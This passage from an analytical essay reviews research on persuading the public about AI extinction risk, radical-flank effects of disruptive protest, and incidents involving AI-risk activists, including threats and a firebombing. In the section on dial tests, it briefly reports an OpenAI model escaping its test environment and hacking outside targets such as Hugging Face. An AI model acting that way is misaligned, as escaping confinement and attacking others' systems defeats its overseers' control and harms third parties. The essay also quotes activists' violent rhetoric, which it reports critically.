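The newcomers are the most interesting group to campaigners because most of the public are newcomers too, but the 60% figure represents only nine of 15 people. The survey also asked about familiarity only after the event, when someone who had just heard several striking new arguments may have decided that they had known very little beforehand.

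The audience had chosen to attend an evening talk about a book with an alarming title. Their median estimate was 50% before Soares spoke, whereas AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. Self-selection alone doesn't make people raise their estimates during a talk, but it means we can't expect the same rise among people who would never have come. They might be harder to persuade, though their estimates would also have more room to rise.

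The event probably caused most of the change, since outside news can hardly explain a shift in about an hour. But without a control group, it is hard to know how much of the change reflected what people actually believed. Even though the survey was anonymous, some people may have raised their answers because they liked the speaker or could tell what the organisers hoped to find. A comparison group at an equally confident talk about some other danger would have shown how much answers rise for these reasons alone.

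Forty people also answered the first survey but had no matching answer to the second. If none of them changed their minds, the share who raised their estimates falls from 33% to 22%, and the average rise falls from about six points to about four. Nobody surveyed the audience again weeks later, so it is unknown whether the effect lasted.

The Harvard and Seismic results are compatible. Seismic's respondents compared single sentences and said what would make them act, while Soares's audience heard an hour of argument and said what they believed. An hour of argument may make extinction plausible to people whom a single sentence would not convince. That would favour talks and long videos over slogans, if campaigners can get people who aren't already interested to attend or watch.

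### Why did extinction come last?

Trippenbach and colleagues use three ideas from psychology to explain why messages about existential risk performed poorly. They acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that any of these ideas applies to AI, but their own results and other studies allow a rough test of each.

The evidence doesn't fit well with their first idea, that the main problem is people avoiding thoughts of death. According to terror management theory, a reminder of death makes people defensive, so they cling to what they already believe and dismiss the message. Other messages about death should then fail too. But messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than messages about inequality, which needn't involve anyone dying. Messages about children did better still, even though the focus groups kept bringing up teenagers who had killed themselves after talking to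 chatbots. Hoes and Gilardi's readers also became more inclined to believe in catastrophe after reading about it. Psychologists dispute the theory, since a large replication project failed to reproduce one of its standard results. Avoidance of death could still explain why some people believe the warning and then do nothing, but none of these studies measured that.

Trippenbach and colleagues also think that people underestimate exponential growth. Something that doubles every year is about a thousand times larger after ten years, and most people guess far too low. People who make this mistake about AI will find a rapid takeover unrealistic. The bias is real, but it probably isn't what keeps most people from worrying about AI. Wilson cites a 2023 survey by the research group Rethink Priorities in which 67% of American adults thought AI was at least moderately likely to become more intelligent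 than people, while 72% worried about AI little or not at all. Evidently, many people think AI could well become that intelligent and still worry little about it.

The bias could matter more for when people expect the danger to arrive. In the same survey, 9% thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% thought so for within 50 years. People who underestimate growth would put the danger too far off, but even people without the bias would give a higher figure for a longer period. Researchers could test the bias's effect by teaching one group how doubling works and comparing its worry about AI with that of an untaught group.

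The last explanation, that extinction has no connection with people's own lives, has the best support. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025. Of these, 48.6% thought AI was very or extremely risky for society, 34.7% for the average American and 24.1% for themselves. The question was about AI in general, but people who feel safe from it probably feel at least as safe from superintelligence.

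Campaigners may be able to make AI risk feel less distant. *The As-If Machine* (2026) describes two experiments on other remote policy risks, one about cuts to science funding and one about satellites. The researchers randomly gave people an AI-generated scenario tailored to their own lives, a scenario written by experts, or an unrelated interactive task. According to the paper's subtitle, the personalized scenario made distant risks "feel close". Its effect is untested for a danger as strange as losing control of AI.

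Personal experience can't be the full explanation either, because few Americans have lived through an attack with weapons of mass destruction. Trippenbach and colleagues discuss a similar objection, that *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, affected public opinion and policy. They reply that every schoolchild had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that many adults remembered the Second World War. If such pictures are enough, people may need a real example, whether or not it happened to them.

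### A real escape

The newest message test suggests the same conclusion. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on two rounds of focus groups that the firm ran with conservative and liberal men and women in July and August 2026. In a dial test, people listen to a script and turn a dial to show how they feel about each part.

The first script used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies, to argue that people should worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. The second script replaced those warnings with the story of an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked outside targets, including the AI company Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard about the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious concluded that the change had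 a "sizable persuasive effect" and that warnings about future risks no longer seemed like fearmongering.

The evidence is suggestive at best. Engagious gives no sample size, and it didn't assign people to the two scripts at random. Between rounds, it also added an open admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, and replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which users didn't believe of themselves, with the claim that AI is dehumanising. Any of these changes could have contributed to the result.

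A survey by the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, fits the idea that concreteness matters. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reported the views of almost 6,200 Americans on when AI companies should face major fines. Among voters, 69% supported a penalty if an AI system went rogue and shut down a power plant, and 70% if one persuaded a depressed teenager to commit suicide. Loss of control, the central concern of the extinction warning, drew about as much support for a penalty as harm to a child once it had a definite victim and culprit. Agreeing that a company should pay a fine is easier than joining a campaign, though, and the institute had an interest in showing support for regulation.

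Campaigners with modest goals may not need to convince people that AI could cause extinction. In Engagious's first round, people supported six specific measures, such as government testing and a switch to turn AI off in a crisis, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The six did not include a pause. A campaign for a treaty asks people to give up much more of what AI might offer, so it probably depends on convincing them that the danger is extreme.

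### Who people trust

Engagious's first round is also one of the few tests that offer evidence about messengers. The three executives did not persuade conservatives, even though many conservatives admire Musk. Conservatives may have distrusted the other two, or wanted an example instead of an authority. There is more evidence on whom people trust in general.

*Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) uses surveys of the Annenberg Public Policy Center's national panel of American adults. The researchers asked 1,716 people about AI scientists and scientists in general in February 2025, and 1,538 about climate scientists in November 2023. People rated each group on 13 qualities from 1 to 5, with higher scores more favourable. The table shows five of these qualities.

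| Quality | AI scientists | Climate scientists | Scientists in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.83 | 3.91 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.62 | 3.56 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.31 | 3.19 |
| Avoid unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.99 | 2.85 |
| Benefit me | 3.34 | 3.29 | 3.88 |

AI scientists did worst overall. People thought them nearly as competent as other scientists but much less trustworthy. Many respondents probably took "AI scientists" to mean the people building AI, and gave low marks because they disliked what those people were doing. The lowest score was for unintended consequences, which Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio warn about. Someone who distrusts AI scientists for that reason may well listen to one who shares the concern, so the ratings may be less of a problem than they appear for campaigns that rely on Hinton and Bengio.

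Trust in AI scientists also depends much less on politics than trust in climate scientists does. Liberals rated climate scientists 1.32 points higher than conservatives did, but the gap for AI scientists in 2025 was 0.28. Liberals and conservatives may therefore respond similarly to an AI researcher, though probably neither group will be very receptive.

The Collective Intelligence Project, which studies how people around the world live with AI, compared a wider range of messengers. It has surveyed more than 6,000 people in 70 countries over seven rounds, according to CleanTechnica's *Study Suggests People Trust AI More That Government And Social Media*. In the project's 2026 trust ranking, only family doctors and public research institutions came above AI chatbots. Faith leaders, corporations and civil servants came below them, and 58% of people trusted chatbots more than their elected representatives.

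The ranking suggests that campaigners have neglected doctors, whom almost none of the projects to recruit messengers have sought out. The low ranking of clergy is less discouraging than it looks, because their own congregations may trust them much more than the public does. Suppose that a third of people belong to a congregation and 80% of those trust its leader, while only 20% of everyone else trusts faith leaders. Average trust would be 40%, but a pastor speaking to a congregation would still be trusted by 80% of the listeners. The ranking of chatbots could matter more, because someone who hears a warning at church may go home and ask a chatbot whether it is true.

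Both surveys measured general trust, which is different from persuasion. A messenger's persuasiveness is how much more people change their minds when that person delivers a message than when someone else delivers the same one. Patients who trust their doctor about blood pressure may not expect the doctor to know anything about superintelligence. Knowledge of the subject may matter more than general standing, as it seems to have for the gossip columnist in Hovland and Weiss's experiment.

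People probably don't simply follow messengers who resemble them, either. The best-known people warning about AI are men, yet Eom and colleagues found that 51% of women and 45% of men thought AI very or extremely risky for society. Women might have been even more worried if more of the messengers had been women, but a survey can't show that.

### The same warning from different people

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a pastor, a doctor or a scientist is most persuasive when warning about extinction or loss of control from AI. Researchers would have to give randomly assigned groups the same warning, attributed to different messengers. Campaigners who choose messengers are therefore relying on general theories of persuasion, trust surveys and experiments about other subjects.

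Toscano and Stone showed people statements about AI by well-known figures without naming the speakers. Pope Leo XIV's call for AI builders to "cultivate moral discernment" won the agreement of 60% of voters, Senator Josh Hawley's charge that AI works against working people won 44%, and the investor Marc Andreessen's claim that developing AI is a moral obligation won 32%. These figures measure only agreement with the statements, and the Pope's was by far the mildest. If the researchers had shown the names to half the sample, they could have measured how much knowing that the Pope was speaking changed agreement.

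Field randomly gave AI experts one of four texts. Stuart Russell's summarised the main worries about controlling AI, Leopold Aschenbrenner's described a vivid near-future scenario, and Bill Joy's was mostly about other technologies. The fourth was a news article that avoided discussing existential risk. Each text had a different author, so if one had persuaded more experts, it would have been impossible to tell whether the author or the argument was responsible.

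*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) has the right design for testing messengers, but it covers other policies. Everyone assigned to a policy read the same message about it. The researchers told some people that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a policy expert had, and gave the rest no author. They chose policies on which people had weak opinions so that the label would have the best chance of having an effect. Even so, naming an AI as the author didn't make the message less persuasive.

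If a machine can persuade as well as a human expert, the words may matter more than the name attached to them. But the policy expert in that experiment was anonymous, and the readers had no personal tie to the messenger, such as they might have to someone who had visited them in hospital or taught their children. Hovland and Weiss found large differences between named sources. An experiment on AI risk would have to include messengers the participants know, which is hard to arrange through an online survey. Researchers could instead recruit congregations and have either the pastor or a visitor read the same text aloud.

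An online version would be a useful start, but it would have to be large. *The As-If Machine* planned for 300 people in each group, enough for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.23 standard deviations. The difference between two people delivering the same warning is likely to be smaller than the effect of the warning. The sample needed grows with the inverse square of the effect size, so detecting an effect a third as large would take nine times as many people, or 2,700 in each group. A study with five groups, one for each of four messengers and one with no named messenger, would need 13,500 people.

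Wilson paid $125.71 to recruit 80 people online for a three-minute survey, or about $1.57 each. At that price, the whole experiment would cost roughly $21,000. A longer survey would cost more, but the Future of Life Institute planned to spend almost five times that $21,000 on online creators every month.

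## Does protest win support for a cause or lose it?

People judge the messenger as well as the warning. If a few protesters block the doors of an AI company, onlookers who disapprove may also think less of other groups with similar aims, including those that obey the law.

Sociologists use the term "radical flank effect" for the change, up or down, in support for a movement's moderate groups that its more radical groups cause. Haines, in *Radical Flank Effects*, says that "radical" and "moderate" depend on how legitimate outsiders consider a group's aims, rhetoric and tactics. One prediction is that radicals reduce support for moderates, because people carry their impression of one group over to the next. The opposing prediction is that radicals help moderates by contrast, because a group that waves placards looks reasonable beside one that throws stones.

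Researchers have tested both predictions, mostly on climate and animal rights groups. A single protest can move support for the radicals, the moderates and the cause in different directions, so the results are easier to follow if we treat the three separately.

### The radicals themselves

Groups that use extreme tactics usually become less popular. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes six experiments by Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff on movements including those for animal rights, against abortion and against Donald Trump. Protests that people saw as harmful or highly disruptive made them identify less with the cause. The researchers call this the "activist's dilemma" because the actions most likely to get a movement noticed are also likely to put people off.

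*Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* describes a much larger experiment, with 8,001 French people. Participants either read about a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure, or were in a control group. The more extreme the action, the more support the activists lost. People also became less willing to join the climate movement and less supportive of climate policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies.

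Asking people directly how a protest affects them is less informative. In the University of Pennsylvania's *Public Disapproval of Disruptive Climate Change Protests*, 46% of Americans said that disruptive but nonviolent protest lowered their support for action on climate change, and 13% said it increased their support. Yet a survey experiment by the same researchers found no effect on beliefs. Some people probably use the question to express annoyance with the protesters.

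### Do moderate groups gain?

The best-known evidence for the contrast prediction comes from *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022), which reports two online experiments with 2,772 Americans in total. Each participant read about two groups in the same movement. The first group had moderate or radical aims and used moderate or radical tactics, in all four combinations. The second group was moderate, and its description was the same for everyone.

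The first experiment was about animal rights. In the radical-tactics versions, activists blocked traffic and office entrances, poured blood and entrails over streets and meat trucks, and in some cases advocated violence against farmers. The second was about climate change, and the radical activists damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. The radical aim was to end all use of fossil fuels within a year, while the moderate aim was to phase them out of cars and heating over 15 years.

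Reading about one group's radical tactics raised people's support for a moderate group from 5.01 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale in the animal rights experiment, and from 69.3 to 73.2 on a 100-point scale in the climate experiment. Both increases are about 0.14 standard deviations. At that size, a random person who had read about radical tactics would rate the moderate group higher than a random person who hadn't about 54% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. In the climate experiment, people also became more willing to sign the moderate group's petition or attend its events.

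A radical aim made no reliable difference to support for the moderates. Simpson and colleagues suspect that the public judges a group more by its actions than by its mission statement. Republicans, Democrats and independents responded in much the same way.

The researchers randomly assigned people to read different versions, so the difference in tactics almost certainly caused the difference in ratings. The researchers are less sure why. People who had read about radical tactics thought the moderate group less radical and identified with it more, which fits the idea of contrast, but they might have identified with it because they already supported it. People also read about the two groups within minutes of each other, which favoured contrast. In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics reduced support for the radical group by 0.95 points on the seven-point scale, about four times what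 the moderate group gained.

*The Radical Flank* (Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, 2024) tested plainly violent groups. In its first experiment, 485 people in Britain read about a campaign against a university's plan to offer fewer environmentally friendly meals. One group, PlanetVeg, protested peacefully. The other, SuperGreens, was peaceful in one version, but in another it harassed people who wouldn't sign its petition and injured a security guard. Support for PlanetVeg was 3.36 out of seven when SuperGreens was peaceful and 4.12 when it was violent, a difference of half a standard deviation.

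Their second experiment, in which 455 Americans read about protests against fracking in Utah, gave a different result. Support for the peaceful group rose by only 0.16 standard deviations, which could have been chance. The violent group got less support when it appeared beside a peaceful group than beside another violent one. According to Faunalytics' *The Influence Of Radical Flanks On Social Movement Support*, people who already sympathised with the cause reacted most clearly. So the contrast between peaceful and violent groups may affect potential recruits more than opponents.

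Kane (2025), in *Replication of The Radical Flank*, repeated the British experiment with 127 Americans and found almost no effect (0.03 standard deviations). With so few people, the true effect could be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.4. That range excludes the original effect of half a standard deviation but includes the 0.14 that Simpson and colleagues found. Reliably detecting an effect of 0.14 takes about 1,600 people, close to the size of their climate experiment.

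The French result is harder to dismiss. The study tested for a gain in support for a more moderate climate group and found none. If the four protest groups and the control group were equal in size, each had about 1,600 people, enough for a good chance of detecting an effect as small as 0.1.

*They're going too far*, an Austrian experiment with 1,407 adults, suggests one reason why results differ. The presence of radicals raised support for a moderate group when the moderates publicly distanced themselves from the radicals' actions, but not when they endorsed those actions. People saw the moderates who distanced themselves as less radical and identified with them more. The moderates in the American experiments gained support without saying anything about the radicals, so a public statement may not always be necessary, but endorsing the radicals does seem to remove the benefit.

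| Experiment | People | Change in support for the moderate group |
|---|---|---|
| Simpson and colleagues, animal rights | 1,116 | +0.14 standard deviations |
| Simpson and colleagues, climate | 1,656 | +0.14 |
| Dasch and colleagues, university meals | 485 | +0.50 |
| Dasch and colleagues, fracking | 455 | +0.16, possibly chance |
| Kane, university meals | 127 | +0.03, possibly chance |
| *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* | 8,001 | No gain found |
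| *They’re going too far* | 1,407 | A gain only if moderates kept their distance |

Apart from the 0.50, these figures are what we would expect if moderates gain a little in some circumstances and nothing in others. There is no sign in the American and British experiments that moderate groups lose support because of radicals. But every experiment in the table measured how people reacted to a description they had just read, usually of an invented group.

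### A week on the motorway

Researchers have looked for the effect in a real campaign as well as in online surveys. From 7 to 11 November 2022, members of Just Stop Oil, a British climate group, stopped traffic on the M25 motorway around London by climbing the gantries above it. Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, knew the dates in advance and had YouGov survey the same 1,415 people just before and just after. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024) later published the study in a scientific journal as *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*. Brent Simpson also led the 2022 experiments, so the two findings aren't entirely independent.

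Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. This rise alone doesn't show that protest helped, because the United Nations held its annual climate conference, COP27, from 6 to 18 November, and the news was full of climate stories. But the researchers found that people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to have warmed to Friends of the Earth, and this link was unlikely to be due to chance.

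Taken at face value, the link with awareness of Just Stop Oil explains only about a third of the rise in support for Friends of the Earth, or a little under one percentage point of the 2.6. Support rose by 0.09 points for each extra point of awareness. Average awareness rose by 0.21 points, which would account for a rise in support of about 0.02 points, compared with the actual rise of 0.06.

The protest may not have caused even that third. Nobody assigned people at random to hear about the blockade, and someone who started following climate news that week would probably have learned more about both groups. The researchers reply that such a person should also have become more supportive of climate policies, but awareness of Just Stop Oil was not linked to greater support for them. This is a reasonable reply, but random assignment would have given stronger evidence. The first survey may also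 have prompted people to compare the two groups by asking about both.

The study also found hints of polarisation. Among people who felt little in common with Friends of the Earth, those who knew more about Just Stop Oil tended to support climate policies less, while the reverse was true among people who felt close to Friends of the Earth. This pattern was clear when the researchers compared people's overall levels of awareness and support, but when they compared how the same people had changed over the fortnight, it was weak enough that it could have been due to chance. The blockade may have turned unsympathetic people slightly against climate policy, but the study doesn't establish that it did.

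### What happens to the cause

A disliked campaign can survive if people come to support its demand. In the 2022 experiments, radical tactics didn't change people's views on climate policy or their plans to eat less meat. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports two similar studies, one of 178 Australian students and one of 511 people in Britain. People who read about activists blockading a property and spraying it with paint thought worse of the activists but became more concerned about the climate, and their support for climate action didn't fall. Social Change Lab ran three surveys of about 2,000 people each around Just Stop Oil's protests in spring 2022 and also found no loss of support for climate policies.

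In a British randomised trial, Boiled Frogs' *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*, people who read a news article about disruptive protest were more likely to name the environment among the country's top problems. They were also slightly more likely to support policies such as phasing out new petrol cars, but less likely to call themselves environmentalists, apparently because they wanted less to do with the people who campaign on the issue.

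In the French experiment, by contrast, support for climate policy fell along with support for the activists. Less popular causes may be more likely to lose support this way. After the British group Animal Rising disrupted the Grand National horse race, Rogers, Özden and colleagues found that people who were more aware of the protest were more accepting of using animals for entertainment and thought worse of vegans. According to Social Change Lab's *How do different protest tactics and messaging strategies affect attitudes towards animals*, later research suggested that this backlash didn't last.

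Scholars of protest expect a similar difference between causes. Social Change Lab surveyed 120 of them, and 69% thought disruption could help a cause with high public awareness and support, such as climate change. For a cause with little of either, 48% thought it would be effective and 42% ineffective. They also thought protests worked better when aimed at the institutions responsible for the harm. But 78% of the British public told YouGov that disruption hinders a cause. The scholars have read more of the evidence, but people who choose to study protest may also be inclined to think it works.

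*Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* (Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues, 2026) followed two German climate groups over time through 2,376 news articles and 225,121 reader comments. Fridays for Future held authorised marches, while Last Generation blocked roads and vandalised property. The researchers used a language model to classify how favourable each text was to Fridays for Future, and checked its ratings against those of human readers.

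At left-leaning news outlets, every ten extra articles about Last Generation in the previous 30 days were associated with 7% higher odds of a more favourable comment about Fridays for Future. Ten extra articles about Fridays for Future were associated with 10% lower odds, perhaps because readers were tired of the group. At right-leaning outlets, ten extra articles about Last Generation were associated with 5% lower odds, and ten about Fridays for Future with 4% higher odds. So in the short run, the radical Last Generation helped the more moderate Fridays for Future among sympathetic readers and hurt it among hostile ones.

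The advantage on the left didn't last. Over the whole period, 100 articles about Fridays for Future were associated with a 14% rise in the odds of a more favourable comment at left-leaning outlets, compared with 7% for the same number about Last Generation. The study can't prove cause, and people who comment on news sites are hardly typical. But it spans years of coverage, whereas the experiments last minutes, and Mayrhofer and colleagues suggest this is why the two kinds of research often disagree. Experiments measure people's initial irritation, which may fade once they get used to a group.

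### Marches, riots and rain

All of this evidence concerns what people tell researchers. Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) instead examines how Americans voted after Black-led protests between 1960 and 1972. Counties near nonviolent protests moved towards the Democrats in presidential elections by 1.6 to 2.5%. Violent protests shifted news coverage from civil rights to what Wasow calls "social control". In 1968 they moved white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9%, perhaps enough to decide that year's presidential election.

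The evidence of cause is stronger for the finding on violence than for the one on nonviolent protest. Places with and without riots probably differed in many other ways, so comparing them directly would mislead. Wasow instead used rainfall in April 1968, after the murder of Martin Luther King. Rain keeps people off the streets, and it doesn't depend on how a county was going to vote. If wetter places had fewer riots and swung less to the Republicans, the riots probably caused some of the swing. Wasow had no similar source of random variation for the nonviolent protests, which may have taken place where opinion was already moving.

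Other researchers have used rain to study peaceful protest. Madestam and colleagues (2013) found that rain on the day of the Tea Party's anti-tax rallies in April 2009 cut the Republican vote at a later election by about one percentage point. The Democratic vote didn't rise to match, so the rallies seem to have worked more by getting sympathisers to vote than by converting opponents. Hungerman and Moorthy (2023) found that people surveyed years later cared less about the environment in places where it had rained on the first Earth Day, 22 April 1970. Rain on other days around that date had no such effect, which is good evidence that the gatherings themselves mattered.

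These studies are the strongest evidence that peaceful protest can win support, but they cover some of the largest movements in American history. The first Earth Day drew millions of people, and a march of 300 can't be expected to measurably change a county's votes.

Violence doesn't always have the same effect either. Dasch and colleagues cite research on the Black Lives Matter protests of 2020 that predicted more support for the protesters' main policy goals among conservatives living near a mix of peaceful and violent protests. They also cite a riot in Barcelona that reduced support for the anti-austerity movement. But the 1968 result is a serious warning, because Wasow measured a loss of votes.

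### Small crowds and similar names

Nobody appears to have published an experiment on protests about AI. In Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, Social Change Lab's director wrote that there was "virtually no empirical research" on mobilising people around AI governance, and asked for money to test messages. Social Change Lab ran a trial with 3,467 British adults in March 2026, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. The trial compared kinds of harm from AI, and extinction again did worst, scoring 14 out of 100 for willingness to act. It didn't test whether marches or blockades change people's minds.

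We therefore have to reason from other movements, and AI differs from them in important ways. The climate study relied on a group that 92% of British adults said they had heard of, whereas far fewer people can name an AI protest group. Suppose that 5% of the public had heard of Stop AI, which blockades offices, and 5% had heard of PauseAI, which keeps to lawful protest. At most 5% would know both. If the contrast between them raised support for PauseAI by four points out of 100 among those people, the national average would rise by at most 0.2 points. The 5% is invented, but the contrast can't raise support much while the groups are this obscure.

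People who do hear of the groups may mix them up. In the experiments, participants read a separate description of each group and answered questions to check their understanding. Someone who glances at a headline about arrests outside OpenAI gets no such help, and PauseAI, Stop AI and Stop the AI Race have similar names. Anyone who thinks PauseAI organised the blockade will see PauseAI as the radical group rather than the reasonable alternative.

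The animal rights experiment gives a rough estimate of how many people could mistake radicals' actions for PauseAI's before PauseAI lost support. Radical tactics lowered support for the group that used them by 0.95 points and raised support for the moderates by 0.24. If a share *q* of the audience blames the moderates for the radicals' actions, the average change in support for the moderates is 0.24(1 − *q*) − 0.95*q*. This is zero when *q* is 0.24/1.19, or about 20%, so PauseAI would lose support overall if more than about one in five people who heard about a blockade thought PauseAI was responsible. The real threshold could be quite different, because sitting in front of an office door is much milder than throwing entrails at trucks and would produce both a smaller loss and a smaller gain.

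Leicht, in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, makes the same point without the arithmetic. He accepts that radicals can help moderates who are clearly distinct from them, but doubts that AI safety groups will be distinct enough. Most people outside the field don't know it well, so its most visible protests will shape their view of it, and opponents will gladly blur the differences between groups. Simpson and colleagues also warn that opponents could reverse the effect by convincing the public that two groups are really one. Leicht's worry is sound, though nobody has measured how often people confuse these groups. A cheap survey could test this by describing a recent protest and asking who organised it.

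Stop AI's call for a permanent ban on superintelligence probably doesn't help PauseAI, though campaigners might hope that it makes a pause look like a compromise. In both of the 2022 experiments, only the radicals' tactics reliably affected support for the moderates. Passers-by may also see little difference between the two groups' tactics. PauseAI UK's march in February 2026 was peaceful, but Transformer reports that it briefly stopped traffic on a major London road.

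Some differences favour the AI groups. They protest mostly at the offices of AI companies, and scholars of protest think that kind of target works best. AI also divides the American parties much less sharply than climate change does, so there may be no large hostile camp ready to react as readers of Germany's right-leaning outlets did. The groups' main weakness is that the public pays little attention to their issue, and disruptive protest seems to raise attention even when people dislike the protesters. *Go mobilize*, a comparison with the campaign against genetically modified crops, argues that small AI protests have already received far more news coverage than their size would suggest.

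That coverage is most useful to PauseAI if it keeps people from confusing the groups, and the Austrian experiment suggests that publicly stating disapproval can help. But most people have never heard of Stop AI, so when PauseAI condemns a blockade, much of its audience may be hearing about the blockade for the first time.

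## What are the reputational risks of each strategy?

No group chose the two incidents that did most to connect campaigns about AI risk with violence, unlike the blockade of an office door. In November 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat that callers to the police attributed to a co-founder of Stop AI. In April 2026, somebody threw a firebomb at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the suspect had posted on PauseAI's public forum.

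### The missing co-founder

Stop AI grew out of a disagreement over tactics. Guido Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner met through PauseAI, according to UnHerd, and both wanted to use direct action, which PauseAI doesn't allow. "I kicked them out," Holly Elmore of PauseAI US told Goldman, because they had pushed for illegal protests. They founded Stop AI in 2024. Elmore's decision upheld the rule that volunteers obey the law, but it also left the two running their own group, where PauseAI US couldn't restrain them.

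The founders' language fitted badly with Stop AI's promise of nonviolence. In September 2024, Reichstadter wrote that if people took precautions against AI developers in proportion to the danger, "many would have a bullet put through their head". Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher and one of the movement's sharpest critics, quotes him in her Techdirt article *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*. In October 2024, Kirchner told a podcast that activists' criminal records wouldn't matter if everyone would soon be dead.

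In November 2025 Kirchner asked for access to Stop AI's money, and one of its leaders, Matthew Hall, refused. Stop AI says Kirchner then assaulted Hall and renounced nonviolence. The group expelled Kirchner, blocked his access to the money and told the police he might be a danger to AI developers. On the morning of 21 November, members found his home in West Oakland unlocked and empty. OpenAI locked down its offices that day and told employees to remove their badges when leaving and avoid clothes with its logo.

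It is still unclear what Kirchner threatened to do. Callers told the police that he had talked of going to several OpenAI offices to "murder people". But Stop AI said publicly that it knew of no specific threat, and a member of OpenAI's security team told staff there was no sign of a threat in progress. Futurism's *OpenAI Locks Down Office After Violent Threat* noted that it wasn't yet certain Kirchner was the activist. About two weeks later, the full headline of Futurism's *Anti-AI Activist on the Run* said police had warned that he was "Armed and Dangerous", though according to Techdirt, the police had said only that he could be.

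Kirchner was also due in court on 21 November over a blockade of OpenAI. He failed to appear, and a judge issued a warrant for his arrest for missing the hearing, not for the threat. He was still missing in mid-April 2026, and no court appears to have considered the threat or the alleged assault.

One of his co-defendants, Wynd Kaufmyn, did stand trial. A jury convicted the 69-year-old retired teacher over a blockade in February 2025, and she began a jail term on 14 August 2026. IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) reported that the term was seven days and that she was apparently the first person jailed for an anti-AI protest. San Francisco District Attorney Brooke Jenkins said in a statement that the verdict rejected the idea that protesters "can endanger public safety as a means to an end". The protesters had chained an office door and sat down. Her remark had some basis, because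 a chained door could trap people in a fire, but someone who heard it and remembered the lockdown might easily imagine something much worse than a sit-in.

### Thirty-four messages

In the second case, a bottle of burning fuel set fire to a gate at Altman's house at about four in the morning on 10 April 2026. Nobody was hurt. According to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026), the authorities allege that Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw the bottle and then went to OpenAI's headquarters, where he hit the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down. Police arrested him and found kerosene, a lighter and a document that discussed "our impending extinction". Prosecutors say he also had a list of AI executives' names and addresses.

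State prosecutors charged him with attempting to murder Altman and a security guard, and with other felonies. The charges carry penalties from 19 years to life in prison. He also faces two federal charges, one for the firebomb as an unregistered weapon, with a maximum sentence of 10 years, and one for damaging property with explosives, with a maximum of 20 years. He pleaded not guilty in the state case in May. Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026) reports that his public defender, Diamond Ward, called the attack "a property crime at best".

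The defence says that Moreno-Gama was suffering from acute psychosis. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that at a hearing on 8 July, the court heard he had a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, which is treatment in place of prosecution. Ward said the defence wasn't seeking it at that point. The judge set a preliminary hearing, which tests whether there is enough evidence for a trial, for 19 August. As of July, no court had convicted him or ruled on his state of mind.

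News reports sometimes made the case sound more settled than it was. OPB quoted the federal prosecutor, Craig Missakian, as saying that the authorities "will treat this as an act of domestic terrorism". In the longer quotation in NTD's *Man Charged After Molotov Cocktail Attack on OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's Home*, Missakian said they would do so if the evidence showed an attempt to change public policy or coerce officials.

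PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says that Moreno-Gama had joined its public Discord server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, though moderators found one ambiguous and gave him a warning. He held no role, joined no campaigns and attended no events. Goldman quotes a message from December 2025: "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." He had also joined Stop AI's forum and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Stop AI says somebody told him yes, and he stopped posting.

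Both groups have an interest in playing down the connection, but investigators can check their statements against Discord's records. A few commentators called Moreno-Gama a "PauseAI activist" anyway. Fortune's headline called him "a 20-year-old AI doomer" (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026, *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman*). Opponents use "doomer" for nearly anyone who talks about extinction, so the label groups the suspect with people like Geoffrey Hinton.

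A PauseAI moderator who was banning Moreno-Gama began deleting his messages, as the group normally does with banned users, but stopped when colleagues realised that the police might need them. John Sherman, who hosts a podcast about AI risk, took down an interview with Kirchner and a documentary about Stop AI, but Weiss-Blatt had already saved both. Deleting such material probably does more harm than leaving it up with a note condemning violence, because critics usually have copies and can criticise the deletion too.

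### Does talk of extinction lead to violence?

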